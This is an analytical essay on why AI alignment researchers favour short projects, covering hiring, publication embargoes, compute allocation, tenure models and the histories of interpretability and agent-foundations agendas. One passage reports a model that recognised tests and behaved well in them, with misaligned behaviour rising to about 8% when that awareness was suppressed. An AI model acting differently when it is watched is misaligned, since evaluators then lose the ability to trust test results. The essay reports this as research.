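Contacts seem to matter a lot in hiring. Ojstersek (2026), in *Inside OpenAI*, reports from an interview with Sulman Choudhry, ChatGPT's head of engineering, that OpenAI relies heavily on personal networks, especially when hiring leaders. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his team, says that taking on someone he already knows is much easier than assessing a stranger.

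Newcomers should therefore have the strongest motive to publish, because they have few contacts. Competition among them has also grown. Applications to the MATS mentoring programme rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

### Researchers who skip formal papers

Many people doing quick alignment work aren't keen to publish it formally, which suggests that the wish for a publication record isn't the main reason for quick projects. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too slow.

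In a 2023 forum post, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed more ordinary reasons for not publishing. Safety researchers outside universities had told him that they already worked with the people they wanted to reach, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that everyone was busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Beliefs about AI explain this behaviour better than career planning does. Hilton's imagined researcher expects AI to arrive soon (a high AI arrival rate in the earlier model) and would hurry even with a permanent job.

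But researchers who skip conferences can still share their work publicly. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. A preprint or forum post reaches a future employer sooner than a conference paper, so a researcher who wanted quick recognition might also skip the conference. Researchers who chose quick projects and shared the results only within their organisation would be better evidence against the publication motive. According to *Reflections on OpenAI*, most of that company's safety work goes unpublished, but this could be the company's choice rather than the researchers'.

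### What counts inside a lab

A researcher who plans to stay has to satisfy their current employer, which may value things other than papers. Choudhry told Ojstersek that OpenAI has no fixed promotion cycle. Managers discuss staff throughout the year, for example going through engineers who joined in the past 90 days, and can promote anyone who consistently works at the next level. They sometimes cancel formal reviews because they have already given the feedback.

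Choudhry was describing engineers who build products, and researchers may have a different system. If they have the same one, it could help slow work, because nobody would have to finish a paper in time for an annual review. But managers who try to recognise work soon after it happens would find more to recognise in a project that produces something every month.

*Reflections on OpenAI* says that the company has historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. It doesn't mention papers as a route to promotion. It says researchers choose and pursue their own problems, and tend to leave alone those that seem boring or already solved. On Codex, the coding product its author helped launch, people measured everything in paid subscriptions. The essay also praises how quickly OpenAI changes direction, though researchers partway through a multi-year project might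 see that as a drawback.

Anthropic's recruitment material describes the work it wants, but not how it decides on promotions. According to its hiring page, the company cares about the size of its impact rather than the sophistication of its methods, and prefers to find the simplest solution and then improve it. In a job posting, its alignment science team looks for people who prefer "fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts". Someone who wanted to spend six years alone on a theory would be a poor match for that job, so a selection effect could explain why the team's projects were quick.

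However, Anthropic predicts in its standard job text that the most valuable AI research will be "big science", and says that the company works as one team on a few large efforts. Large efforts can last for years, but colleagues can finish them when someone leaves, so expecting to leave should discourage slow work less.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers appear to have more say over their topics. In *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Rohin Shah writes that team members generally choose what to work on. They have to convince him that they have a plausible account of how a project would do good, and find enough collaborators to move at a reasonable pace. On Frontier Safety, managers assign somewhat more of the work.

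A ten-year agenda could meet both conditions. But a researcher who is about to leave may have more trouble finding collaborators, since colleagues have little reason to join a slow project whose leader will soon be gone. Someone who expects to leave could therefore end up with shorter projects because colleagues may not join long ones, even if that person would happily start one.

None of these accounts includes a lab's criteria for promoting alignment researchers or shows how much a paper counts compared with a product or an internal result.

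### Computing power and commercial use

Labs also influence projects by deciding who gets computing power. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a *Financial Times* report syndicated in the *Irish Times*, cites ten current and former employees who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers there apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models were often refused, or got too little to test their ideas.

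Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do there. He was interested in models that keep learning from new data without losing what they already know. People close to him said the company's leaders had turned down his requests for staff and computing power.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and that hundreds of projects had come from researchers themselves. Both accounts could be accurate, because Chen's long-term research includes a plan to build an automated AI researcher, which probably depends on language models. OpenAI could therefore spend heavily on long-term research while refusing most people who work on anything other than language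 models. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly objected to Tworek's scientific approach, not to how long it would take.

*Reflections on OpenAI* reports that safety research gave more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with making bioweapons, than to theoretical ones, such as AI systems seeking power. All of these practical risks could also damage the business. This supports the view that labs favour safety work with commercial use, but it doesn't show that the work is less valuable or that it is quick. Stopping a model from helping someone make a bioweapon matters apart from any commercial benefit, and doing it reliably might take years.

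Hilton told Transformer that he was "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure at OpenAI between 2018 and 2023, though he thinks it would probably be different now.

Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Shah was recruiting and Chen was answering critics, while people who have quit may dwell on the problems that made them leave. Others may hold back their views. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some DeepMind researchers in Britain have contracts forbidding them from ever criticising the company. In autumn 2026 an executive told staff that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left, and the company removed the post-employment restriction for new hires.

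### DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind used to be an unusually good place to publish. In 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to an analysis reported by Sifted. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review, with a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Seven current and former scientists described the change to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

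Some papers never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind held back research that made its Gemini models look bad beside competitors, and sometimes research that exposed weaknesses in other companies' systems. The second kind matters for safety because finding weaknesses in AI systems is a large part of the field. According to Nolan, DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

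Rules like these could push researchers out. One researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish ruins a research career, and ITdaily reports that some people left for this reason. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) describes leaving Google after seven years of studying how AI systems fail under attack. Getting papers approved had become so hard that he could publish only by forcing his way through, whatever the rules said. He moved to Anthropic after more than twenty hours of conversations persuaded him that its staff treat safety findings as something to share. He admits that other people might not get the assurances he received.

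Carlini is also one of the few researchers to have publicly stated how long they expected to stay. He planned to spend one year at Anthropic because he thought AI was changing too fast to commit for longer. Starting a non-profit or taking a university post would have meant committing for two or three years, whereas he could leave a company after two months if it went badly. But he intended to continue the same line of research during that year. Uncertainty about the future shortened his commitment to an employer but did not make him give up a long-running research programme. The individual projects within that programme may well have been short.

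Stricter rules could instead make the people who stay more willing to take on slow internal problems, since they have less reason to chase papers if they can't publish. None of the DeepMind staff in these reports describes such a benefit, however. At OpenAI, a former employee told Transformer that the review process shaped which projects people would attempt. If a paper might never be cleared, he said, people wondered why they should "pour all this time into it". Researchers lose more time when a long project is refused than when a short one is.

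Publication review also makes long projects riskier. Suppose a lab blocks a quarter of all papers (an invented figure). A researcher who spends four years on one paper then has a one-in-four chance of publishing nothing. Someone who writes eight half-year papers can expect to lose two, but will almost certainly publish something unless the lab objects to the whole topic. Both lose a quarter of their work on average, so the difference matters only to researchers who dislike risk. It would push them towards shorter projects even if they never planned to leave.

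Any time researchers save on papers may also go to products instead of slow research. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". According to Reuters' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin used a meeting of hundreds of employees in April 2026 to urge DeepMind to move faster. In August, staff learned that some teams would move from DeepMind to its parent company, although the lab's leaders said day-to-day work would stay the same.

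These reports concern DeepMind as a whole, and its alignment researchers may have kept more freedom than most. Not everyone who left did so over research policy. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes one researcher's failed campaign against the company's military and government contracts.

### Pressure that grows as departure nears

Almost all the pressure these researchers describe comes from the employer. If a lab gives computing power mainly to work on its chatbot, or hires people who like fast projects, the effect on researchers is the same no matter how long they will stay, so a longer contract wouldn't help. But the wish for a visible paper should grow as a job search approaches.

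An embargo combines the two kinds of pressure. The lab applies it regardless of anyone's plans, but it costs the most to people who are about to leave. Suppose the next employer counts only papers that are already public on the day the researcher leaves. With a constant leaving rate λ, a paper finished at time *t* and held back for half a year counts with probability

e^(−λ(*t*+0.5)) = e^(−0.5λ) · e^(−λ*t*)

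The embargo therefore multiplies the chance that any paper counts by e^(−0.5λ). This is a loss of about 6% at the earlier estimate of DeepMind's leaving rate, about 0.12 a year, and 28% if the average stay is 18 months. The loss is the same for a four-year project as for a half-year one, so the embargo wouldn't change a researcher's choice between them. It would mainly encourage people to work on topics they can publish straight away.

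A known leaving date changes this result. Without an embargo, someone with two years left could finish a two-year project and publish it just before leaving. With a six-month embargo, the paper would appear six months after they left, so the longest project that could help with their job search would take 18 months. An embargo could therefore shorten the projects of people on fixed contracts while having little effect on those of permanent staff.

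If wanting to publish strongly affects which projects researchers choose, DeepMind researchers who expected to leave soon should have moved away from embargoed topics more than colleagues who expected to stay. If both groups moved equally, the lab's shift in focus to Gemini would explain the change better. The comparison would have to include people who resigned over the publication rules, since they probably cared the most about publishing.

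## What happened to two long agendas when people changed jobs

Ambitious interpretability and agent foundations have both lasted longer than most jobs in AI, so their histories show what can happen to a slow agenda when its researchers change jobs. The biggest retreats came from people who changed their minds about the research while keeping their jobs. This suggests that losing unfinished work when people changed employers was not the main danger to these agendas.

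### One programme at three employers

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, worked at Google, moved to OpenAI, and then co-founded Anthropic. Evan Hubinger presented Olah's thinking to other alignment researchers in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (November 2019). By 2023, at Anthropic, Olah was concentrating on superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. He left the problem of scaling up to large models for later.

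Olah left OpenAI around the end of 2020, at about the same time as Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and several other safety researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on alignment theory for many years, wrote in its June 2024 newsletter that these departures followed concerns about OpenAI's commitment to solving the alignment problem. MIRI was describing the whole group from outside, and Olah's own reasons may have been different.

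His programme survived two changes of employer, but he had the unusual advantage of being a co-founder, who can help decide what a company researches and hire people to do it. A junior researcher who joins an established lab usually has to fit into existing work.

By the time Olah was at Anthropic, the agenda also depended much less on him. Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda in September 2025. Nanda heads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which took up sparse autoencoders in the months around Anthropic's paper on them, *Towards Monosemanticity*. Publishing let people at a rival company continue the work without anyone changing jobs.

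| Researchers | Employer | Years on the agenda | What changed, and the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Google, OpenAI, then Anthropic | From before 2019 to at least 2023 | Moved twice and kept the agenda; reasons for moving uncertain |
| Neel Nanda's team | Google DeepMind | Until 2025 | Gave up the ambitious goal because of disappointing progress and new opportunities |
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | At least until late 2025 | No change; argued that the agenda was making progress |

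### Giving up the goal and keeping the job

Nanda told Wiblin in September that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. His team, which had lost confidence in that version, announced its change of direction in December 2025.

In early 2024 the team measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reproduce a model's internal activity using only a few components at a time. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

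The researchers learned more once they tested sparse autoencoders on specific tasks. They had predicted that a detector built from sparse-autoencoder components would work better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

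An example from Anthropic also influenced the team. Tests of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite the effort the field had put into them.

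Google DeepMind also lists obstacles to full reverse-engineering. One is self-repair. When researchers disable a component of a network, other parts compensate, which hides what that component did. The team accepts that full reverse-engineering might still be achievable with more time and investment. It describes the work as one bet among several and doesn't say everyone should stop.

Longer contracts wouldn't have changed these test results. They might have made people more patient with them, but the team complained that it had spent months without learning whether the approach worked. A longer stay would also have given it more time to continue in the wrong direction.

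Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the longer agenda the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to looking for a bug by making a program print messages, which each give a little information but together can suggest a misleading picture. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which lets a programmer watch the program run. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Someone who understands why the fix works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

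Gao agrees with Nanda's team that researchers need regular evidence of progress, but he would accept direct measures of understanding. For example, researchers can replace part of a model's activity with what their written explanation predicts, then check whether the model performs worse. Nanda's team wants researchers to show that even ambitious work helps with useful tasks. If the most useful discoveries come only after many years of building understanding that has no immediate use, the DeepMind team's standard could lead researchers to stop too early. Gao's standard could keep them busy for years on progress that leads nowhere if full understanding is impossible.

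Gao also says that nobody wants to write a paper using a stricter test of understanding, because the new result may look no more impressive than an old one that passed an easier test. Researchers about to look for a job would have even less reason to write it. Expecting to leave seems most likely to harm the agenda in this way, although Gao doesn't mention how long researchers stay in a job and thinks the field should solve the incentive problem by valuing rigour more.

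A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because no person could hold all its detail in mind. The commenter argued that if "ambitious" just means getting better partial explanations, it hardly differs from the pragmatic approach, but still wanted the field to pursue most of the ambitious agendas, partly because they seemed more likely to work on future systems. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* points out that ambitious work might eventually guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what pragmatic work could achieve on that scale. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from later in December, says the ambitious and pragmatic sides are each right about something important.

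People were still working on the ambitious agenda in 2026. The posts that link to Gao's essay include a June retrospective on a workshop that applied statistical physics to ambitious interpretability, and a January post about models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remain uninterpreted. A typical frontier model is many millions of times larger than these, so the agenda is still at an early stage.

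The tenure explanation predicts the opposite of what happened at the two labs. OpenAI loses staff faster than Google DeepMind in SignalFire's company-wide figures, so its researchers should have been quicker to abandon slow work. Instead, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed direction, while Gao at OpenAI argued for continuing. This is weak evidence because it covers only two teams, which may not be typical of their companies.

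### MIRI closes its own programme

MIRI began concentrating on agent foundations in 2013 and kept a team working on it until June 2024. Few employers would support such abstract research for eleven years.

| Researchers | Employer | Years on the agenda | What changed, and the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and colleagues | MIRI, then independent | At MIRI until June 2024, then on their own | MIRI ended the team |
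| Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI throughout | Sponsored the team until 2024 | Doubted that the work would produce significant results in time |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center, then the US AI Safety Institute | Alignment research since about 2013, including agent foundations papers | Moved twice; reasons uncertain |

The retreat was gradual. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the organisation moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017. By December 2020 Soares had concluded that this newer programme had "largely failed". MIRI continued to support the agent foundations team on a smaller scale, keeping it the same size rather than trying to expand it.

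In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than the leaders expected. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the update, writing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

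The following June, MIRI announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations team would leave to continue its work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly doubtful that such work would produce results soon enough. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, before deciding to separate.

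This explanation combines a forecast about AI with a judgement about the research, and the forecast alone probably wasn't enough. In late 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI, and the median answer was in nine years. That implies an arrival rate of about 0.08 a year in the earlier model. Even if AGI made unfinished work worthless, a ten-year project would then have to be worth about 30 half-year papers instead of 20. That is a serious handicap, but people who thought the theory might prevent human extinction could easily have accepted it. Soares and Yudkowsky presumably also thought the work would take much longer than ten years or was unlikely to succeed, unless their own forecasts were much shorter than the median.

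MIRI wasn't short of money either. In its end-of-year update for 2024, it projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and said this was more than it had typically had during past fundraisers. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It was unsure whether its old funders would support the new strategy, so keeping the research might even have been financially safer.

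MIRI lost faith in the agenda first, and the team's researchers lost their jobs as a result, so their departure can't be an example of people neglecting slow work because they expected to leave. Someone who looked only at the dates could easily think the departures ended the agenda, because a long agenda and several long jobs ended together.

### What the researchers could take with them

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) describes a large loss of research time, even though agent foundations should be easy to take to a new job and the team members intended to continue. Discussions about the team's future took up much of the first half of the year, and grant and job applications followed. In August, more than a month after losing his job, he still had no funding. He had set up a page where people could support his work directly, but he didn't expect it to become his main income.

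The group also found it hard to stay together. According to a comment on MIRI's newsletter, a new network called AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several former members but received relatively little, and the work still had no organisation to host it. Another view in the same discussion was that the researchers were probably better off following their own ideas than trying to agree on a shared agenda, but that an organisation clearly helps with administration.

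Demski's experience shows that a theorist can keep every idea and still lose months of working time. If each job change adds half a year to a four-year project, people who move often will finish fewer such projects, even though they never have to start over. But job changes would also delay a series of short papers, so the lost time isn't necessarily a reason to prefer short papers.

Hubinger had left MIRI before the team closed. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, he wrote that it could make sense for a safety-minded company to build cutting-edge models in order to study them and influence other labs, though he was quite uncertain about this. He kept a MIRI affiliation and thought the institute should hire more researchers, so his move is weak evidence that people left because they had lost faith in MIRI.

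### Leaving a lab to do slower research

Changing jobs can also help long-term research, as with the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Christiano founded it as a non-profit in 2021, after leaving OpenAI. One of his later research interests is heuristic arguments, which aim to explain a model's behaviour more rigorously than informal reasoning does, but without a full proof. This is long-term theoretical work with no obvious product.

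By June 2024 Christiano had moved again, to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. ARC, which he founded, continued after he left, and Jacob Hilton now runs it. Continuing would have been much harder if the research had depended on one person with a grant.

Hilton's career is a useful comparison because he did two different kinds of work. At OpenAI he worked on WebGPT, a system that let a language model search the internet and was a direct predecessor of ChatGPT. He then moved to ARC, an organisation devoted to theory, where his research was slower. This doesn't show that ARC changed his preferences, since he may have moved there because he already wanted to do that kind of work.

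Richard Ngo made similar choices. He left DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, for less money and prestige. He later worked at OpenAI, and when it closed the team he worked with, he left rather than stay with much less freedom to choose his research. People like Ngo may leave a lab after a short stay because they want to do open-ended research. A study that counted only job changes would classify their careers as unstable and miss that they moved to protect the kind of research they wanted.

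### The reasons people gave

Sorting the cases by cause leaves very little for job changes to explain, at least if the stated reasons are true.

| Cause | Cases | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Job changes | Olah and Christiano moved between employers | Their research continued, and colleagues carried on ARC's work |
| Expected arrival of advanced AI | MIRI; part of the reason at Google DeepMind | MIRI ended its team, and DeepMind gave more weight to results within five years |
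| Doubts about the approach | Nanda's team; MIRI's 2017 programme | The teams moved to different work |
| Funding | Demski and other former MIRI researchers | They continued, but with delays and less organisation |

Researchers can also end a long agenda because they doubt the approach, even when others find it promising. In an essay on his website, the researcher Daniel Tan writes that he gave up interpretability because he was pessimistic about it, just as practical demonstrations were appearing and other people were becoming more optimistic. He found the timing frustrating. Someone who mainly wanted to improve their prospects for the next job would have had good reason to stay in such a popular field.

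But these cases are few, and successful moves are much easier to find than failed ones. A famous researcher who takes a programme to a new company leaves a trail of papers, while someone who drops a promising idea in the last month of a fellowship may never mention it. As an invented example, suppose 90% of the agendas that survive a job change leave a public trace, but only 10% of those that end do. If a fifth of all agendas survived, survivors would make up about 69% of the visible cases. A history of well-known people could therefore make long agendas seem much more likely to survive a job change than they are.

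The people in the table also had unusual advantages. Olah and Christiano could found organisations, and MIRI had supported its team for years. Their experience is weak evidence about new researchers with one-year contracts, who fit the claim best and are the least likely to appear in a history of the field.

### Ngo's rival explanation

Researchers can also be sincerely mistaken about their own reasons. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers at the labs gradually talked themselves into doing work that already suited their employers and their own ambitions. If he is right, neither job changes nor the researchers' public arguments explain much of the shift away from slow research.

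Ngo begins with scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a version around 2018. All three then worked on a simpler technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They justified it as a step towards the more ambitious proposals, but Ngo says that work on those proposals mostly never followed. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither got very far.

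The simpler technique was also very useful commercially. It made language models follow instructions and, together with WebGPT, led to ChatGPT. An early Anthropic paper described training a helpful assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo argues that by then much of the work called alignment was hard to tell apart from building better products.

Ngo blames a habit of judging research by its expected effect on the world. The future could go so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which their preferred project helps. For example, some researchers defended making AI better sooner by arguing that later progress would then be slower and safer. Ngo thinks people often accepted such arguments because they wanted influence, money or prestige, or were afraid to criticise powerful colleagues. He includes himself, and says being close to power was a large part of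 why he joined OpenAI.

Ngo's explanation leads to a different prediction from the claim about tenure. A permanent contract would remove the fear of losing unfinished work, but the company's most prestigious projects would be just as attractive. Permanence might even make people more reluctant to criticise an employer they expected to stay with for decades.

Irving's career also suggests that job changes spread the pragmatic work. When he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, the lab's leaders doubted the value of language models, and he helped persuade the lab to build large ones. In 2020 he and a colleague began Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led work on a version trained with human feedback. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021. Being able to take research to a new job therefore helps whatever research people choose to take, and at the labs this was often work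 with quick practical results.

But pragmatic work isn't always short. The research from the early experiments with human feedback to ChatGPT took several years. Ngo objects mainly that it aimed to make systems work instead of understanding them, which is a complaint about its purpose more than about how long it took to pay off.

Ngo's evidence comes from public papers, books about the labs and his own memories, and he has to guess at other people's motives. Some details are in dispute. Christiano has argued that human feedback wasn't very important to ChatGPT, because training on good example conversations would have had a similar effect. Ngo replies that, in OpenAI's own comparison, people preferred a small model trained with feedback to one more than a hundred times larger that had learned only from examples. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that the small model may have learned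 the tastes of those particular judges. After readers gave him more evidence, Ngo also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an important paper.

The sharpest disagreement came from the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, who thought that restricting which questions researchers may ask would be bad for science. Ngo answered that he wants more curiosity about how AI works and doesn't want to forbid topics. If lab researchers sincerely believe that practical work is the best way to understand AI, there is no need to explain their choices by ambition or self-deception.

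Another reply came from a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague. In early 2023 the group discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, but chose not to publish them and instead worked on a theory of agents made up of other agents. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The member thinks the group would probably have grown if it had pursued the practical ideas. This suggests that slow research and short stays can also go together because choosing slow work makes it harder to keep people. The group's funding has improved since the start of 2026, and it is now growing.

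A third commenter returned to how long people stay. Many newcomers work on AI control, which means finding ways to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to cause harm. The commenter thought that small grants and short training programmes pushed these newcomers into running experiments by about the third day, and that they might have done better to spend six weeks reading and then two weeks writing proposals.

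Those eight weeks would take up nearly half of a four-month fellowship, so the short stay is a plausible cause of the hurried work. But the commenter also suspected that mentors would welcome a request for six weeks of reading, and that newcomers were afraid to ask. If so, some projects could be less hurried without anyone staying longer.

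## Whether academics and independent researchers work on longer horizons

Researchers outside the AI companies seem to do almost all the work on agent foundations, even though many of them have less secure funding than company staff. If short stays were the main cause of short projects, company staff would probably do most of this work.

### How long each group can count on

Doctoral students usually have three to six years to finish their degree, depending on the country. Postdocs, who work on temporary contracts after finishing a doctorate, usually have one to three years. Tenured professors can stay until they retire, while the tenure-track professors in Myers and Tham's survey were on average about two and a half years from their tenure decision. Independent researchers can count on funding only until their current grant ends. When Wentworth began his work on abstractions, he planned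 to spend at least six months on it with grant funding.

Lab jobs normally have no end date. SignalFire's retention figures imply average stays of about nine years at Anthropic and five at OpenAI, if leaving rates stay constant. Neither lab guarantees those years, but a typical employee can reasonably expect more time than someone on a one-year grant.

Funders can renew grants. If each renewal has probability *r*, the chance of four years of unbroken funding is *r*³ with one-year grants, which need three renewals, and *r*⁷ with six-month grants, which need seven. With an invented renewal rate of 80%, these chances are 51% and 21%. The earlier model gives an Anthropic employee a 64% chance of staying four years. To match that, a researcher would need a renewal rate of 86% on one-year grants or 94% on six-month grants.

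The table gives the break-even value of a four-year project in half-year papers, assuming that researchers lose unfinished work when their position ends.

| Position | Chance of four more years | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | Near 100% | 8 |
| Doctoral student with five years left | Near 100% | 8 |
| Lab employee, 80% two-year retention | 64% | 9.8 |
| Independent, one-year grants | 51% | 11.5 |
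| Lab employee, 67% two-year retention | 45% | 11.7 |
| Independent, six-month grants | 21% | 20 |
| Postdoc with two years left | 0% | No value is high enough |

An independent researcher on one-year grants therefore has about as much time to finish a project as an OpenAI employee does, though more freedom in choosing it.

New doctoral students do surprisingly well in the table, though they also need papers for their thesis and next job. By the third year of a five-year doctorate, they no longer have time for a four-year project.

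The groups also lose different things when a position ends. A lab researcher who moves to a rival still has a salary but probably has to leave the code behind. An independent researcher whose grant runs out keeps all the notes and code but may have to take a job that leaves no time for them.

### Who works on the slow agendas

The best available list of who works on what is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the survey behind the Shallow Review website. It sorts a year of public work into about 70 agendas and names some of the people on each. It doesn't systematically record their employers, but it separately names about a hundred people under five AI companies. Comparing the two sets of names, which the review doesn't do itself, gives a rough idea of how many people on each agenda work at a lab.

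The count includes each person named under an agenda once per row and leaves out organisations. People in the agent foundations row aren't counted again under other theory. A person counts as lab staff if their name also appears under OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI or Meta. The last column adds anyone named as an author of work that the review lists under one of those companies.

For comparison, the bottom row combines three agendas that consist largely of experiments on existing models: detecting when a model lies, monitoring its written reasoning, and finding out what further training changed inside it. Some of the names come from a second copy of the review, also by Arb Research.

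| Agenda | People named | Also named as lab staff | Lab staff or authors of lab work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight other theory agendas | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Three experimental agendas | 34 | 7 | 11 |

None of the 41 people in the two theory rows appears under a lab. Agent foundations has only eight names, so its lack of lab staff could easily be chance. If each person had the same 7-in-34 chance of appearing under a lab as people in the bottom row, a group of eight would contain no lab staff about one time in six. A group of 41 would contain none less than one time in ten thousand. The names aren't a random sample, so this calculation is only a guide, but the gap is probably real.

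The review's closest match to ambitious interpretability is its reverse-engineering row, which names 11 researchers. Two of them, Chris Olah and Leo Gao, work at labs. Others, including David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, work at universities. The lab share is 18% by either measure, compared with 21% for the three experimental agendas by the stricter measure and 32% by the broader one. With only 11 names, one more lab researcher would close much of the larger gap.

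People outside the labs aren't necessarily academics. The theory agendas include work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Abram Demski and Alex Altair, both in the agent foundations row, have worked independently. So the count is weak evidence about whether a university job leads to slower research, since some of the slowest work happens at places that offer nothing like tenure.

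All the theory agendas are small. Arb Research's staff estimates for eight of them add up to between 14 and 73 full-time researchers, some of whom work on several, and it gives no estimate for the ninth, agent foundations. It puts reverse engineering at 100 to 200, and estimates that more than 500 people, mostly on the labs' own training teams, work on improving current models' behaviour step by step. Even if a lab employed a few theorists, they would be a tiny part of its safety work.

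### How reliable the count is

The comparison misses some lab staff because the review gives only "some names" for each company. For example, Emmanuel Ameisen is the lead author of a paper listed under Anthropic but isn't among the company's named staff. The last column corrects for this but may overcorrect, since labs also publish with outside co-authors.

Labs also do theoretical work that the review puts under other headings. Jonah Brown-Cohen, one of the named Google DeepMind researchers, wrote a paper with Geoffrey Irving that proposes new rules for debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge which is right. The review lists it under using AI to solve alignment, not under theory. DeepMind also has a group working on causal incentives. Lab researchers may therefore be doing more slow conceptual work than the zeros suggest, even if they do little work on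 agent foundations.

A more serious problem is that the review is better at finding fast work than slow work. According to the review's *Methodology* page, it covers public work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 and mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about. Its editors moved agendas with no public output that year to the bottom of the list. Someone three years into a ten-year project, with nothing yet to show, could easily be missing. Lab researchers would be especially hard to find, because their employers may not let them describe their work.

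The editors spent only about two hours on each entry, though they asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best. An earlier edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), initially left out Steven Byrnes, who studies how the human brain produces social instincts and whether AI could have something similar. The editors added a section after he pointed this out in a comment. The 2025 edition lists him again, names the Astera Institute as a funder, and links to his plans for 2026. He also appeared in the 2023 edition, so his agenda has lasted at least three years outside the labs. It would have been easy to miss, since the editors estimate that no more than five people work on it.

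Counting names is also safer than counting papers. A commenter from the company AE Studio reported on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), the forum version of the latest edition, that a language model seemed to have invented three titles listed as the company's work, although the links were correct. Counting papers would also favour quick work, since one person can publish several short papers in the time another needs for a long one.

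### What universities and companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison of the two sectors' published papers, but it doesn't measure how long the research took. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities with strong AI research. The team used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics.

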